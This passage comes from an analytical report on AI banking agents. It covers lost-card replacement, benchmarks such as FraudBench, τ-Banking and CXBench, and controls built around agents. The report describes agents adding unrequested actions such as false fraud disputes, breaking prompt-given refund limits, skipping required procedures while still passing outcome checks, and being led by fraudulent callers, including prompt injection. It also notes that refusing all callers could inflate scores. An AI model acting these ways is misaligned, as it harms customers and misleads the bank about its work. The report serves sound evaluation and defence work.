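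Cancelling ranks second even though a cancelled card number cannot be reactivated, because a new card repairs most of the damage and a stranger makes no money from it. But cancelling does not always stop a thief. Merchants and phones often store a "token", a substitute for the card number, and some banks copy these tokens to the new card so that customers need not re-enter their details. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank should be clear in communication about card tokenisation* (2025) describes a man who cancelled his lost cards and then found more than 100 unauthorised payments on the replacements before they had reached him. Somebody had activated a copied token. The bank refunded the $3,000, but it had not put a hold on the new cards when he first rang, and acted only when he visited a branch two days later. An agent that cancels a card after fraud should therefore ask the customer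 which stored payments to keep and, to be safe, keep none by default.

Posting a card to the address on file is fairly safe. UK Finance puts losses from cards stolen in the post at £2.8 million in 2025, less than half a percent of all card fraud losses and down from £12.5 million in 2016. Much of the remaining risk comes from shared letterboxes and mail that isn't redirected after a move. This evidence supports the approach of the European digital bank described earlier, whose agent replaces cards without involving employees.

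A new address removes that protection, but a bank that notices something wrong while the card is in the post can still cancel it before anyone uses it. According to its help page *What should I do if my debit card is lost or stolen?* (2026), Novo lets business customers choose the shipping address, and delivery takes 10 to 15 days.

A digital card involves no such delay, and the most important factor is whether the phone is new to the bank. According to BankSA's *Lost stolen cards*, the bank automatically updates a card that is already in the customer's digital wallet, so she can pay before she activates the plastic one. If she has reported fraud, she has to contact the bank before adding the card again. This distinction is sensible because UK Finance's members keep seeing criminals trick customers into giving up one-time passcodes and use them to register the card on their own wallets.

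A PIN reset comes last because it turns a stolen card into cash, and the bank has no merchant from whom to recover it. It also leaves misleading evidence. The bank's records will show a correct PIN, which an investigator or a model may take as a sign that the customer made the withdrawal. This can matter a great deal to her. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Cards and PINs*, a burglar took three cards and $32,000, and the Scheme agreed that the bank could reject the claim because the PIN was easy to guess. (American law, as described earlier, doesn't make customers pay for carelessness of this kind.)

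### A traveller with one card

The ranking changes for someone who has no other way to pay. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank’s handling of cash request marked by delays and miscommunication* (2026) describes a New Zealander, Rosie, whose bank froze her card over an unusual payment while she was in Australia. When the bank asked whether she recognised the payment, she said she didn't, but that she didn't want the card cancelled because it was the only one she had with her. The bank cancelled it anyway. An emergency card would have taken several days, so she applied for emergency cash, which also took several days and required repeated requests and phone calls.

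The Scheme found that the bank was right to cancel the card, since Rosie had confirmed that the payment was not hers, but that it should pay her $1,000 for the way it handled the cash request. She did not accept. The finding on the cancellation is reasonable, but the card was already frozen, which made it about as safe as a cancelled one. The bank could easily have left it frozen for an hour while it arranged the cash.

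Whether a cancellation is fair can depend on whether the customer has another way to get money. When TSB replaced the card on a customer's main account, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5926186* noted that she had been able to withdraw money at a branch. An AI agent can ask, "Do you have another way to pay today?" and pass the case to an employee if the answer is no. It also has to respect the answer. One customer in *Cards and PINs* didn't have his phone, told the bank that he still had his credit card, and asked it to stop sending text codes to approve payments. The bank blocked both of his cards, leaving him without funds.

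Software has difficulty telling honest travellers from impostors because both want a card sent quickly to an unfamiliar address. Travellers may also have lost the phone they would use to prove their identity. A fraud model will rate many of them as suspicious, with some justification. Refusing all of them is the cheapest policy for the bank, but it also does customers the most harm.

A bank can do better by limiting what a mistake would cost. If a traveller passes a reasonable but imperfect check, the bank might give her a digital card with a total spending limit of $200 until she proves her identity properly. If one such request in 50 came from an impostor, the bank would lose at most $4 per request on average, which seems a fair price for not leaving the other 49 travellers stranded.

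### Stronger checks, waiting periods and notices

In τ-Banking, callers prove their identity by giving any two of their date of birth, email address, phone number and home address. Real banks have long asked similar questions. But many other people know the answers, and a stolen wallet may contain a driving licence that shows two of them. Strong authentication instead combines different kinds of evidence, such as a phone that the bank has registered and the fingerprint that unlocks it.

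Demanding this for everything would irritate customers and lock out those who have lost their phones, so banks usually adjust the check to the risk. Ping Identity's *Financial services journey*, documentation from a supplier of login software, describes a setup that lets routine small payments through and asks for more proof when a transfer is large or something looks suspicious. For cards, the ranking above is a better guide to risk than the amount, since an address change moves no money.

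Stronger authentication also fails when criminals pose as bank employees and persuade customers to read out their one-time codes, a tactic the FBI describes. The code is correct and the customer has the right phone, but the criminal uses the code. He often then changes the password, which locks the customer out. The British consumer group Which? warns in *ID theft and stolen accounts were big in 2025* that such criminals also change account settings to make the fraud harder to spot. After that, a message to the phone number on file may go to the criminal.

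This is why banks send notices to the old contact details when somebody changes them. In the United States, the eCFR's *Identity Theft Red Flags* (2007) requires a similar check for cards. If a national bank receives a request for an additional or replacement card during at least the first 30 days after a change of address, it may not issue the card until it has assessed whether the change is valid. It can notify the cardholder at her former address, or through a previously agreed channel, and give her a prompt way to report a wrong address. It can also validate the change by other means under its own identity-theft programme, or do the check when the address changes, before anyone requests a card.

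Suppose a customer's address changes on 1 June. If a request for a new card arrives on 20 June, the bank has to check the address change before issuing the card. If the request arrives on 10 July, the minimum period has passed, although the bank may set a longer one. A rules engine can apply this rule from the two dates, so there is no reason to leave it to a language model's judgement.

The rule has gaps that a bank should close itself. It applies after a change of postal address but not after a change of phone number or email address. A delivery address given for only one card may not count as a change of address, though the risk is the same. The bank only has to notify the cardholder, and the rule sets no time for her to respond, so a letter to her old home could arrive after the criminal has received the new card.

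A waiting period gives her that time, but it also delays honest customers. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for a card at an address they changed within the last month, and 10 of them are impostors. The bank makes everyone wait three days, and half of the victims answer the notice in time. This stops five frauds but makes 990 honest customers wait a total of 2,970 days. At the British average of £523 a case, the bank saves about £2,600, or less than £1 for each day that an honest customer waited. If every fraud were as large as Joan's, the saving would be about NZ$186,000, or NZ$62 a day. Long waits therefore make sense for accounts where an impostor could reach a lot of money, but are hard to justify for a card with a low limit.

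For plastic cards, the bank can avoid most of this inconvenience by sending the notice, posting the card and refusing to activate it until the three days are over. If the post takes a week, an honest customer never notices the wait. A customer expecting a digital card would notice it, so a low spending limit is usually kinder.

### The lost wallet

Shi and colleagues illustrate their simulated bank with a customer who has lost a wallet containing bank cards and asks the agent to freeze a card. The bank's policy for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead, although freezing would be right for most lost cards. An agent that verifies the customer correctly but freezes the card as she asked fails the task.

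The customer gave permission for a freeze, which she could lift if the wallet turned up, but not for losing the card for days. The bank's rules, however, do not let the agent stop at a freeze. In a real bank, the agent should probably freeze the card immediately, then read the policy and the transactions, tell her that it has to cancel the card and why, and ask how she will pay for things in the meantime. She may object, as Rosie did, and the bank may still be right to cancel the card.

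Shi and colleagues also publish a longer conversation about a lost wallet, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 plays the agent. The customer, Liang Jinhai, thinks he may have lost two debit cards. Because he isn't sure, the agent suggests freezing both. Liang gives his email address, date of birth and phone number, and the agent looks up his record, logs the verification and freezes the cards. It then finds that he also has a credit card and asks whether that was in the wallet. He had forgotten about it, and the agent orders a replacement. This is very good service, and better than a form would have provided.

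Later Liang decides that the wallet is gone and asks for new debit cards. The agent searches the policies again and finds that one of his accounts, a basic one, requires a 48-hour wait between closing a card and ordering a new one. Although Liang is the account holder and his story is true, he can't have that card yet. The agent explains this, closes both cards and orders only the replacement that the rules allow.

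Two details of this conversation would be worrying in a real bank. The agent unfreezes the two lost cards before closing them, presumably because the closing tool doesn't accept a frozen card. If the system crashed between those steps, both cards would work again. The bank should make closing a frozen card a single operation. When his new card arrives, Liang also types its security code and PIN into the chat so that the agent can activate it. A customer should enter those on a separate secure screen that keeps them out of the model's input and the chat log.

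Agents can also do more than the customer wants. *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from Sierra, which developed τ-Banking, reports that many models carry out the right actions and then add "helpful" ones without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card. If the customer never questioned a payment, the agent has filed a false claim in her name. The best model in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now completes about half of its tasks, all of which involve cooperative customers.

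### FraudBench: agents and dishonest callers

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, August 2026) uses the same simulated bank to test whether agents can resist fraud. The agent has 17 tools, including tools to verify identity, change contact details, freeze and unfreeze cards, change PINs, file disputes and transfer money. A second language model, GPT-5.4 Nano, plays a caller who wants something the bank should not give him. Pai and Xian wrote 150 such scenarios by hand and ran 107 of them. Of those 107, 90 cover ten types of fraud, nine for each type. The other 17 are longer "chains", in which something earlier in the conversation makes a later, otherwise normal request unsafe.

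An agent passes only if it meets every requirement that Pai and Xian wrote for the scenario. Typically it must leak no protected information, recognise the warning sign rather than just stall, give the correct reason if it passes the case to an employee, and log any important action. An agent can therefore fail without allowing a theft, for example by stopping the caller but giving the employee the wrong reason.

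The four agents prevented between 49.5% and 64.5% of the attacks.

| Type of attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 8/9 | 7/9 | 7/9 | 8/9 | 30/36 |
| Extracting customers' data | 8/9 | 8/9 | 7/9 | 5/9 | 28/36 |
| Prompt injection | 8/9 | 7/9 | 6/9 | 6/9 | 27/36 |
| Pressure and false authority | 6/9 | 8/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 27/36 |
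| Invented identities | 5/9 | 7/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 25/36 |
| Account takeover | 8/9 | 3/9 | 7/9 | 6/9 | 24/36 |
| Use of stolen personal details | 4/9 | 5/9 | 6/9 | 5/9 | 20/36 |
| First-party fraud | 7/9 | 4/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 16/36 |
| Scams in which the customer sends the money | 5/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 14/36 |
| Money mules | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 5/36 |
| Chains | 9/17 | 8/17 | 4/17 | 4/17 | 25/68 |
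| Total | 69/107 (64.5%) | 62/107 (57.9%) | 57/107 (53.3%) | 53/107 (49.5%) | 241/428 (56.3%) |

The agents did best on card fraud, the category closest to card replacement because it covers freezes, activation locks and PIN rules. They still let through one attack in six. They did worst with money mules, people who pass criminals' money through their own accounts.

The agents did worst on first-party fraud, scams and money-mule cases, where the caller is usually the genuine customer and checking identity doesn't help. They prevented 35 of these 108 attacks (32%), compared with 181 of 252 (72%) in the other seven types. The agents were much better at doubting who a caller was than at refusing a verified customer, which fits Pai and Xian's conclusion that "authentication is not authorization". However, Pai and Xian did not design the test for this comparison, and some types of attack may simply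 be harder to prevent than others.

In the chains, the agent also has to remember earlier messages, because an ordinary request can become unacceptable if the same caller failed a check or admitted something ten messages before. The two weaker agents caught only 4 chains in 17. A bank doesn't have to rely on the model to remember a failed check, because the failure can place a lock on the account that stays in place when the caller changes the subject.

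In these runs, the search tool returned the relevant policy to each agent where Pai and Xian had specified one. When they reran Gemini 3.6 Flash with a full set of search tools and left it to find the policy itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they tested only in this harder setting, scored 55.1%. Pai and Xian attribute the fall to poor searching, but the evidence for that is rather weak. Only 21 of the 107 scenarios had specified documents, and the second run lost three scenarios to technical failures. Successes fell by 16, from 69 to 53. Even if the model would have passed all three lost scenarios, searching alone would have to account for 13 extra failures, mostly among those 21 scenarios. Chance and the effect of having more tools probably explain part of the fall. The lower score is still the better guide to performance in a real bank, where the agent has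 to find the right policy itself.

Each agent attempted each scenario only once. With 107 scenarios, a score of 64.5% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the order of neighbouring agents in the table could be due to chance, and a difference of one or two scenarios within a type of fraud is not meaningful. Stronger models were available by August and might do better, although Pai and Xian warn that a more capable model might also be more willing to go along with a persuasive caller.

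GPT-5.4 Nano also graded the conversations from their transcripts. No program checked the bank's database, so the grader could pass an agent that made a forbidden transfer and then spoke cautiously. Some true scores may therefore be lower. The attacker was also a small model, and a professional criminal would probably be more inventive.

For card replacement, the most serious gap in FraudBench is that it includes no requests from honest customers. Pai and Xian plan to pair the attacks with legitimate requests that look similar, but the published scores cover only attacks. An agent could raise its score by refusing everyone who asks for a card from abroad, and the results would not measure the harm to someone like Rosie.

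## Right result and right procedure: how AI agents perform in tests

In tests with honest customers, the best AI agents now complete about half of a set of complicated banking tasks, and even weaker models get the right result on nearly all of a simpler set. On the simpler set, though, agents got the right result while following the required procedure in only about 6% of attempts.

### Three ways to score the same call

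Suppose a customer phones about the $60 charge she doesn't recognise, and an AI agent takes the call. The outcome is right if the bank's database afterwards contains a dispute for that payment with the correct amount and reason. If she also needs a new card, the database should show the old one closed and a replacement on its way to the right address. A program can check this quickly by comparing the database with the expected version.

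The procedure is right if the agent verifies the customer's identity, tells her about her rights, gets her consent before it cancels the card, and promises nothing that the bank may not deliver. The final database shows little of this. It contains the same dispute whether the agent assured her she would win or explained that the bank has to investigate first.

Researchers measure an agent's reliability with pass^k, the probability that it completes the same task correctly in all of *k* independent attempts, so pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, its pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and its pass^10 is about 35%.

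Two agents with the same average score can differ in how reliably they complete each task. For example, agents A and B might both average 50% on 100 tasks. A always completes the same 50 and never completes the others, so its pass^4 is also 50%. B has an even chance on every task, so its pass^4 is about 6%. Each customer gets only one attempt, so a customer picked at random has the same chance of success with either agent. But the bank can give A the 50 tasks it always completes and send the rest to employees, whereas B isn't safe to use on any of them.

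### The simulated bank

τ-Banking, the simulated bank that FraudBench also uses, measures outcomes and reliability. Shi and colleagues published it in March 2026 with 97 tasks and 698 documents, which include product descriptions, internal procedures and instructions for tools. A task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average, and the longest takes 33 calls. The agent starts with 14 tools, and the documents mention 51 more. If it doesn't find the right document, it can't take the action at all.

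One document explains how to correct a customer's cash-back rewards after the bank has upheld her dispute about them. The agent has to look up the resolved disputes, identify the purchases, unlock the tool that the document names, and calculate the correct points from the type of card and any promotion. The dispute record may already contain an expected figure, but the document warns against relying on it. The agent then enters the points and checks that the change went through. An agent that copies a wrong figure from the record fails the task, even if it was polite and clear with the customer.

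GPT-5.2 plays the customers, following a script at the important moments and improvising the rest. Two people with customer service experience checked 194 of the conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could have made a competent agent fail.

Shi and colleagues tested each agent with several ways of searching the documents and ran every task four times. The best pass^1 was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2 searching the files through a command line, but the pass^4 for that set-up was only 9.3%. The best pass^4 was 13.4%, from the same model with a search tool that matches passages by meaning.

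The published pass^1 to pass^4 figures are enough to work out how many of the 97 tasks each agent completed in all, some or none of its four attempts.

| Successes in four attempts | GPT-5.2, command line | GPT-5.2, search by meaning | Claude Opus 4.5, given the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 9 tasks | 13 | 26 |
| Three | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Two | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| One | 5 | 14 | 12 |
| None | 59 | 57 | 43 |
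| pass^1 | 25.5% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| pass^4 | 9.3% | 13.4% | 26.8% |

If every task had been equally hard, a pass^1 of 25.5% would have meant a pass^4 of 0.4%. The actual pass^4 was 9.3%, which puts GPT-5.2 between agents A and B. It failed 59 tasks every time, and a bank would quickly notice those failures in a trial. The 29 tasks it completed only some of the time are more dangerous, because a bank that tried each of them once could easily see a success and conclude that the agent was ready.

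Four successes are also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that completes a task 80% of the time has a 41% chance of succeeding four times in a row. To be reasonably sure that an agent fails at a task less than 1% of the time, a bank would need about 300 attempts without a failure.

### Why the agents failed

The last column of the table shows scores when the agent receives exactly the documents it needs. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, did best with 39.7%, up from 24.7% when it had to search the files itself. Searching is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the best agent still failed six times in ten even with the right documents. Agents did much worse when given all 698 documents at once than when they searched, with a top score of about 12%.

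Shi and colleagues had language models write an explanation of each failure and then grouped the explanations.

- Poor searching and unjustified assumptions accounted for about 23%. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed that she meant credit cards and never looked at the other accounts.
- Products whose rules affect one another accounted for 14.5%. Agents recommended a savings account with a promotional bonus when another account paid more without one.
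- Doing things in the wrong order accounted for about 5%. The bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while the customer has a dispute pending. When a customer wanted both, many agents took the requests in the order she made them.
- Belief in what customers said, such as the false claim about approved disputes described earlier, accounted for about 4%.

These groups cover less than half of the failures. The third group is easy to underestimate because every action in it can be correct. The agent files a valid dispute and submits a valid request, but the customer is refused credit because of an action the agent took for her a minute earlier.

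### From 25% to 51% in nine months

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, listed a top score of 51.3% on 1 December 2026, twice the best result in March. Qwen3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked first, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The firm runs each task five times, for a total of 485 attempts per model. First and third place differ by four successful attempts, which could easily be chance.

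It calls the test τ³-Banking because the test is part of a larger collection that Sierra released and described in *τ³-Bench*. The tasks are largely the same as in March, but the conditions have changed.

| | March 2026 | May 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Sierra's researchers | Sierra | Artificial Analysis |
| Best model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.8 Max |
| pass^1 | 25.5% | 37.4% | 51.3% |
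| Best pass^4 | 13.4% | 20.6% | Not reported |
| Ways to search | One at a time | By keyword, by meaning and by command line, as the model chooses | By keyword and by exact text |

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists two more differences. GPT-5.4 Mini plays the customer instead of GPT-5.2, and the firm uses a later version of the tasks and the grader. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it switched in August because the old grader sometimes misscored conversations in which the agent recovered from a problem. The firm found that the update moved most models by less than a point on its overall index, but that index averages many tests, so the banking score may have moved by more.

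Faults of this kind are common in tests of agents. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page from a public leaderboard of AI agents, reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in an older test from the same family have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, so even a perfect agent would fail some of them. For τ-Banking, two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked every one. This should have removed most such errors, but the reviewers evidently did not catch every fault in the grader.

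Even so, most of the improvement since March is probably real. In May, Shi and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 searched the documents about 9 times per task, compared with 19 for GPT-5.2, because its queries were more precise. It also searched again whenever the conversation took a new turn, such as when a customer became angry or mentioned a medical emergency, while weaker agents searched once at the start and stuck to their first plan. This improvement is useful for dispute work because a bank's procedure for a customer in trouble often differs from its ordinary one.

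It is harder to say whether agents have become more reliable. Artificial Analysis publishes only pass^1 for τ³-Banking, although it uses pass^5 as the main score in a data analysis test because, it says, a business delegating such work needs the right answer every time. In May, GPT-5.5's pass^4 was 55% of its pass^1. If Qwen3.8 Max had the same ratio, it would complete about 28% of the tasks in all four attempts. This is only a guess, but Artificial Analysis could calculate the actual figure because it already runs every task five times.

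### A notice about a letter

τ-Banking can reward correct procedure only where it leaves a mark in the database, such as an entry showing that the agent verified the customer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBENCH*, scored outcome and procedure separately. Their test, published in October, has 120 tasks spread equally over banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits.

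In one banking task, a customer tells the agent that a cash machine gave him $60 but that the bank took $100 from his account. He reports this orally, and his bank requires customers to confirm oral reports in writing. Regulation E allows the requirement, but the bank has to tell him about it, and give him the address, when he makes the report. A good agent would handle the case like this:

1. It checks his records and establishes that this is an error the regulation covers.
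2. It drafts a dispute about the missing $40.
3. It tells him that he must confirm the report in writing, and where to send the letter.
4. It shows him the draft and asks whether the details are right.

Once he agrees, the code around the model files the dispute. If the agent skips step three, the bank's database still contains the same dispute, so a test that checks only the outcome would count this as a success. Yu and colleagues call this a "false-pass".

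The missing sentence can delay the customer's provisional credit. Under Regulation E, a bank that requires written confirmation and doesn't receive it within ten business days may withhold that credit while it investigates. The bank could hardly rely on a requirement it never mentioned, but a rules engine that checks only whether the letter arrived would withhold the $40 anyway. The customer would then wait weeks for money he should have had after ten business days, and he and the bank might not realise why.

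Completing step four doesn't satisfy step three, although both involve confirming something. When he approves the draft, he lets the bank file the dispute, but the letter is a separate requirement. The agent can explain that requirement in its own words. The test accepts the notice at any point before the agent asks him to approve the draft, which is slightly more lenient than the regulation.

### Right outcome, wrong procedure

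Yu and colleagues ran seven models once on each task, for a total of 840 runs. The agents reached the right outcome in 582 runs (69.3%) and also followed the procedure in 116 of those (13.8% of all runs). In banking, they reached the right outcome in 132 of 140 runs (94.3%) and also followed the procedure in 8 (5.7%). Banking had the highest outcome rate of the six fields and the widest gap between the two rates. A bank that tested only outcomes would have passed 124 banking runs in which the agent did not follow the procedure.

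| Model, all six fields | Right outcome | Right outcome and procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

The models rank differently in the two columns. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ties for first place on outcomes but falls to fifth when procedure counts too. Each model attempted only 120 tasks, so the smaller differences mean little, and only 6 of the 21 pairwise comparisons were statistically significant. The test also can't measure reliability, because each model attempted each task once.

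Agents can follow most of the procedure and still score 5.7%, because a run fails if the agent misses any requirement, even one that the grader rates as minor. If a task had ten requirements and an agent met each of them 75% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten in 5.6% of runs. An agent that met nine of them every time and almost always missed the tenth would score about the same. The second agent would be much easier to fix. If the tenth requirement were to send a notice, for example, the bank could send it automatically. A bank that runs a test like this should therefore look at the score for each requirement before the total.

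The 5.7% is also not the share of conversations that were legal, because an agent can fail a run by breaking one of the test's rules without necessarily breaking the law. Yu and colleagues took 53 rules from American regulations, but some of the checks come from elsewhere. In the insurance tasks, for example, the agent has to read a summary of the policy before it checks whether the caller may report a claim. That order comes from a company's workflow, and agents broke it in 47 of the 466 false-passes. The experts who reviewed the rules were software engineers, not lawyers.

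### How good the grader was

A program checks the requirements about order and permissions, such as whether the customer agreed before the dispute was filed. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the conversation and judges the rest, such as whether the agent made a misleading promise. Most of the result depends on the language model, because it alone rejected 329 of the 466 false-passes.

Yu and colleagues compared its verdicts on 120 conversations with those of a human expert.

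| | Grader passed | Grader failed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passed | 23 | 4 |
| Expert failed | 10 | 83 |

The grader and the expert agreed on 106 conversations (88.3%), but a grader that failed every conversation would have agreed with the expert on 77.5%. When the grader failed a conversation, the expert nearly always agreed, but the expert rejected 10 of the 33 that the grader passed. This suggests that the grader was a little too lenient and that the agents' true scores may be slightly lower than the published ones.

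All 120 conversations came from one model, GPT-5.4 mini, and the researchers had used them to improve the grader's instructions, so the grader may do worse on new conversations. Only one expert labelled them, and another might have labelled them differently. The choice of grading model seems to matter little, though. When GPT-6 Astra graded 720 of the runs instead, the share that passed both checks rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%.

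The choice of models is a bigger limitation. The seven tested include none from Anthropic or Google, and none of the three that lead on τ³-Banking. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which are stronger than the OpenAI models in the table, served only as graders. Among the OpenAI models, the combined score rose from 2.5% for GPT-4o mini to 20.8% for GPT-5.4, so the best current models would probably do better, though how much better is unknown.

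### From a test to a live bank

The tasks in τ-Banking are deliberately hard, and many have nothing to do with disputes or cards, so a bank shouldn't expect its own agent to have the same 51.3% success rate. Most people who report a lost card just want a new one, whereas in one τ-Banking task a customer wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account, in that order. The bank's rules make this impossible because each closure would disqualify him from the account he wants to open next, and he objects when the agent suggests a different order.

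A live bank can also make the agent's work easier. It can give the agent a few pages about lost cards instead of the test's 698 documents, show it the tools it needs, and let it handle only the kinds of case it has completed many times in trials. The instructions in τ-Banking tell the agent to transfer a customer to an employee only if it has no other option and the customer agrees. If she asks for a person when the agent could help, it should try to help first, and may transfer her once she has asked four times. A bank could instead let its agent hand over any case it was unsure about. Some of the failures in the test would then become escalations, which cost the bank money but harm the customer much less.

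In other ways the tests are too easy. The simulated customers write clear English, know their own details and answer the question they were asked. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't vary in expertise as real people do, or use slang, local expressions or broken grammar. Simulated customers also rarely lie, and FraudBench was designed to test agents with customers who do. In CXBench, the simulated customer compares the agent's draft with the true facts and approves it only if they match. A distracted real customer may well approve a draft with the wrong amount, so the 94.3% for banking outcomes probably overstates how well the agent would do in a live service.

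Speed is another problem. In the March test, GPT-5.2 searching through the command line typically took about three minutes to reply to each message, and few customers would wait that long in a chat. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost as well and replied in about 21 seconds. GPT-5.2 without its reasoning step took about a minute and scored 11.6%. A bank comparing models therefore needs to know how fast each one was at the setting that produced its score. Customers on the phone tolerate even less delay. Victor Barres, one of the researchers behind τ-Banking, reported in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap with the weaker text models, those that don't reason before replying.

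The τ-Banking tasks are also public, so developers can train their models on them. A model's score could then rise faster than its performance on a bank's private procedures. A bank can avoid this by writing its own test cases and keeping them secret.

For a bank that only replaces lost cards at the address on file, the τ-Banking average is probably much too pessimistic. An agent at the European digital bank described earlier has completed 10,000 such replacements, although the bank's supplier does not report how many it should have refused. The CXBench result is harder to dismiss as the product of an unrealistically difficult test. Its banking tasks were easy enough for a group of mostly mid-range models to reach the right outcome almost every time, but the same models still left out required steps. Working in a live bank does not make an agent more likely to mention the letter, unless the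 bank builds that in.

### The missing comparison with employees

Neither test includes human employees, so neither can show whether customers would be better or worse off with an agent. Employees also make procedural mistakes, as they did in Joan's case, so an agent that omits a required step in one call out of five might still do better than the people it replaces.

A fair comparison would require giving employees and agents the same cases, drawn from the bank's ordinary mix, with the same tools and documents. The bank in τ-Banking is fictional, so no employee has experience with its procedures. People who first saw its documents on the day of the test would do badly for reasons that don't apply to experienced staff. A bank running the comparison would have to use its own procedures or train people properly on the fictional ones.

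An employee's reliability is hard to measure by giving them the same case four times, because they will remember it. The bank could instead give the case to four different employees. This would measure how consistent its staff are as a group, which is what matters to a customer who can't choose who answers.

The scoring would have to cover procedure as well as outcome, and give more weight to worse mistakes. Sending a card to a criminal should count for more than forgetting to mention a letter, so two groups with the same error rate could receive different scores. The graders shouldn't know whether a person or a program handled the case. The style of a conversation often reveals this, so they might work from a chronological list of events.

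Serious mistakes are rare, so the comparison needs many cases. If employees wrongly refuse 2% of valid claims and the agent 1%, the bank would need about 2,300 valid claims per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if both groups decided the same claims. CXBench, by comparison, has 20 banking tasks. The bank should also test a third group, employees who receive the agent's recommendation, because companies such as Yonder already work this way.

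Many banks record their calls, so they could begin more cheaply by grading several hundred dispute calls handled by employees with the same checklist they use for the AI agent. If employees nearly always mentioned the letter, an agent that usually omitted it would clearly be worse. If employees usually omitted it too, the bank would have found a compliance problem that existed before it bought any AI.

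## Controls built around the agent

A control is something outside the language model that stops, checks or records an action regardless of the model's output. If "Never refund more than $100" appears only in the model's prompt, it is an instruction, which the model may violate, as Qwen3-32B did in ServiceBench. It becomes a control when the program that posts refunds rejects any amount above $100. The instruction remains useful because the model can still promise the customer a larger refund.

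The controls in this table are in the order in which they act on a case.

| Control | Effect when a customer disputes a $60 payment | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool permissions | The agent can open a dispute but can't change her address | It misuses a tool it does have |
| Fixed code for dates and limits | A program works out the deadline and the largest refund | Somebody wrote the wrong rule |
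| A draft to confirm | She sees the payment, amount and reason before the bank files anything | She approves it without reading |
| A second model as reviewer | Another model compares the proposed action with the policy | Both models make the same mistake |
| Escalation to staff | An employee decides a case outside the agent's limits | She approves a recommendation without checking it |
| Action log | The bank's systems record every tool call and its result | Nobody compares it with the conversation |
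| Halt switch | A manager stops automated decisions on one type of dispute | She learns of the fault too late |

### One model in five harnesses

Banks give customers a system made up of a model and the code around it, called its harness, but they tend to compare only the models. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) keeps the model fixed and changes the harness.

Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, built a simulated bank with a short operations manual. He wrote 156 cases in which customers ask for things like a fee refund or the return of an unauthorised payment. When the agent should refuse, the customer pushes back once. The simulated tools block nothing, so if the agent calls a forbidden action, it goes through.

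Four open-weight models ran every case in five harnesses, which makes 3,120 episodes.

- In the pipeline, the bank's code runs all the look-ups first and the model makes one structured decision.
- In the tool loop, the model calls one tool at a time and has the whole manual in its prompt.
- The search harness is the same loop, except that the model has to search for the manual's rules.
- The memory harness adds 80 harmless entries of customer history to the loop.
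- The reviewer harness adds a second copy of the model, which approves or blocks every message and every action that changes an account.

A program scored each episode from the actions executed and the messages sent. It separately counted violations, where the agent did something the manual forbids, and over-refusals, where it failed to do something the manual requires. A correct episode has no violations or over-refusals.

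| Correct episodes | All four models | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 90.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Tool loop | 88.8% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Search | 87.3% | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| Memory | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| Reviewer | 92.1% | 93.6% | 89.7% |

The pooled results differ by less than five points, but Qwen's best and worst harnesses are 11.5 points apart. Qwen was the most compliant of the four models when it had a reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the harness made no detectable difference. A formal test of whether harnesses affect models differently fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so the pattern is likely but not established. It is still a good reason for a bank to test the exact combination of model and harness it plans to use.

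Searching did the most harm when it returned no relevant section. Agents broke a rule in 17.1% of those episodes, compared with 10.3% of the episodes where it returned one. The long customer history raised the violation rate slightly, from 9.6% to 11.1%, and impatient customers had no clear effect.

The study has several limits. The bank and its customers are synthetic, and some of the manual's rules are stricter than the law, so a violation isn't necessarily illegal. The models are of moderate size and ran with reasoning switched off, because Huyut wanted models that a bank could run on its own computers. Stronger models might do better and respond differently to the harness. Seven of the 11 groups of rules were so easy that nearly every agent followed them in most harnesses, so a harness could do little to improve compliance with them.

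### Tools the agent doesn't have

The simplest control is to withhold tools the agent doesn't need. An agent that sends replacement cards to the address on file doesn't need a tool that changes addresses. The bank can also make the card-ordering tool always use the address on file and accept no address from the agent. With both controls in place, a criminal who manipulates the agent still can't redirect the card.

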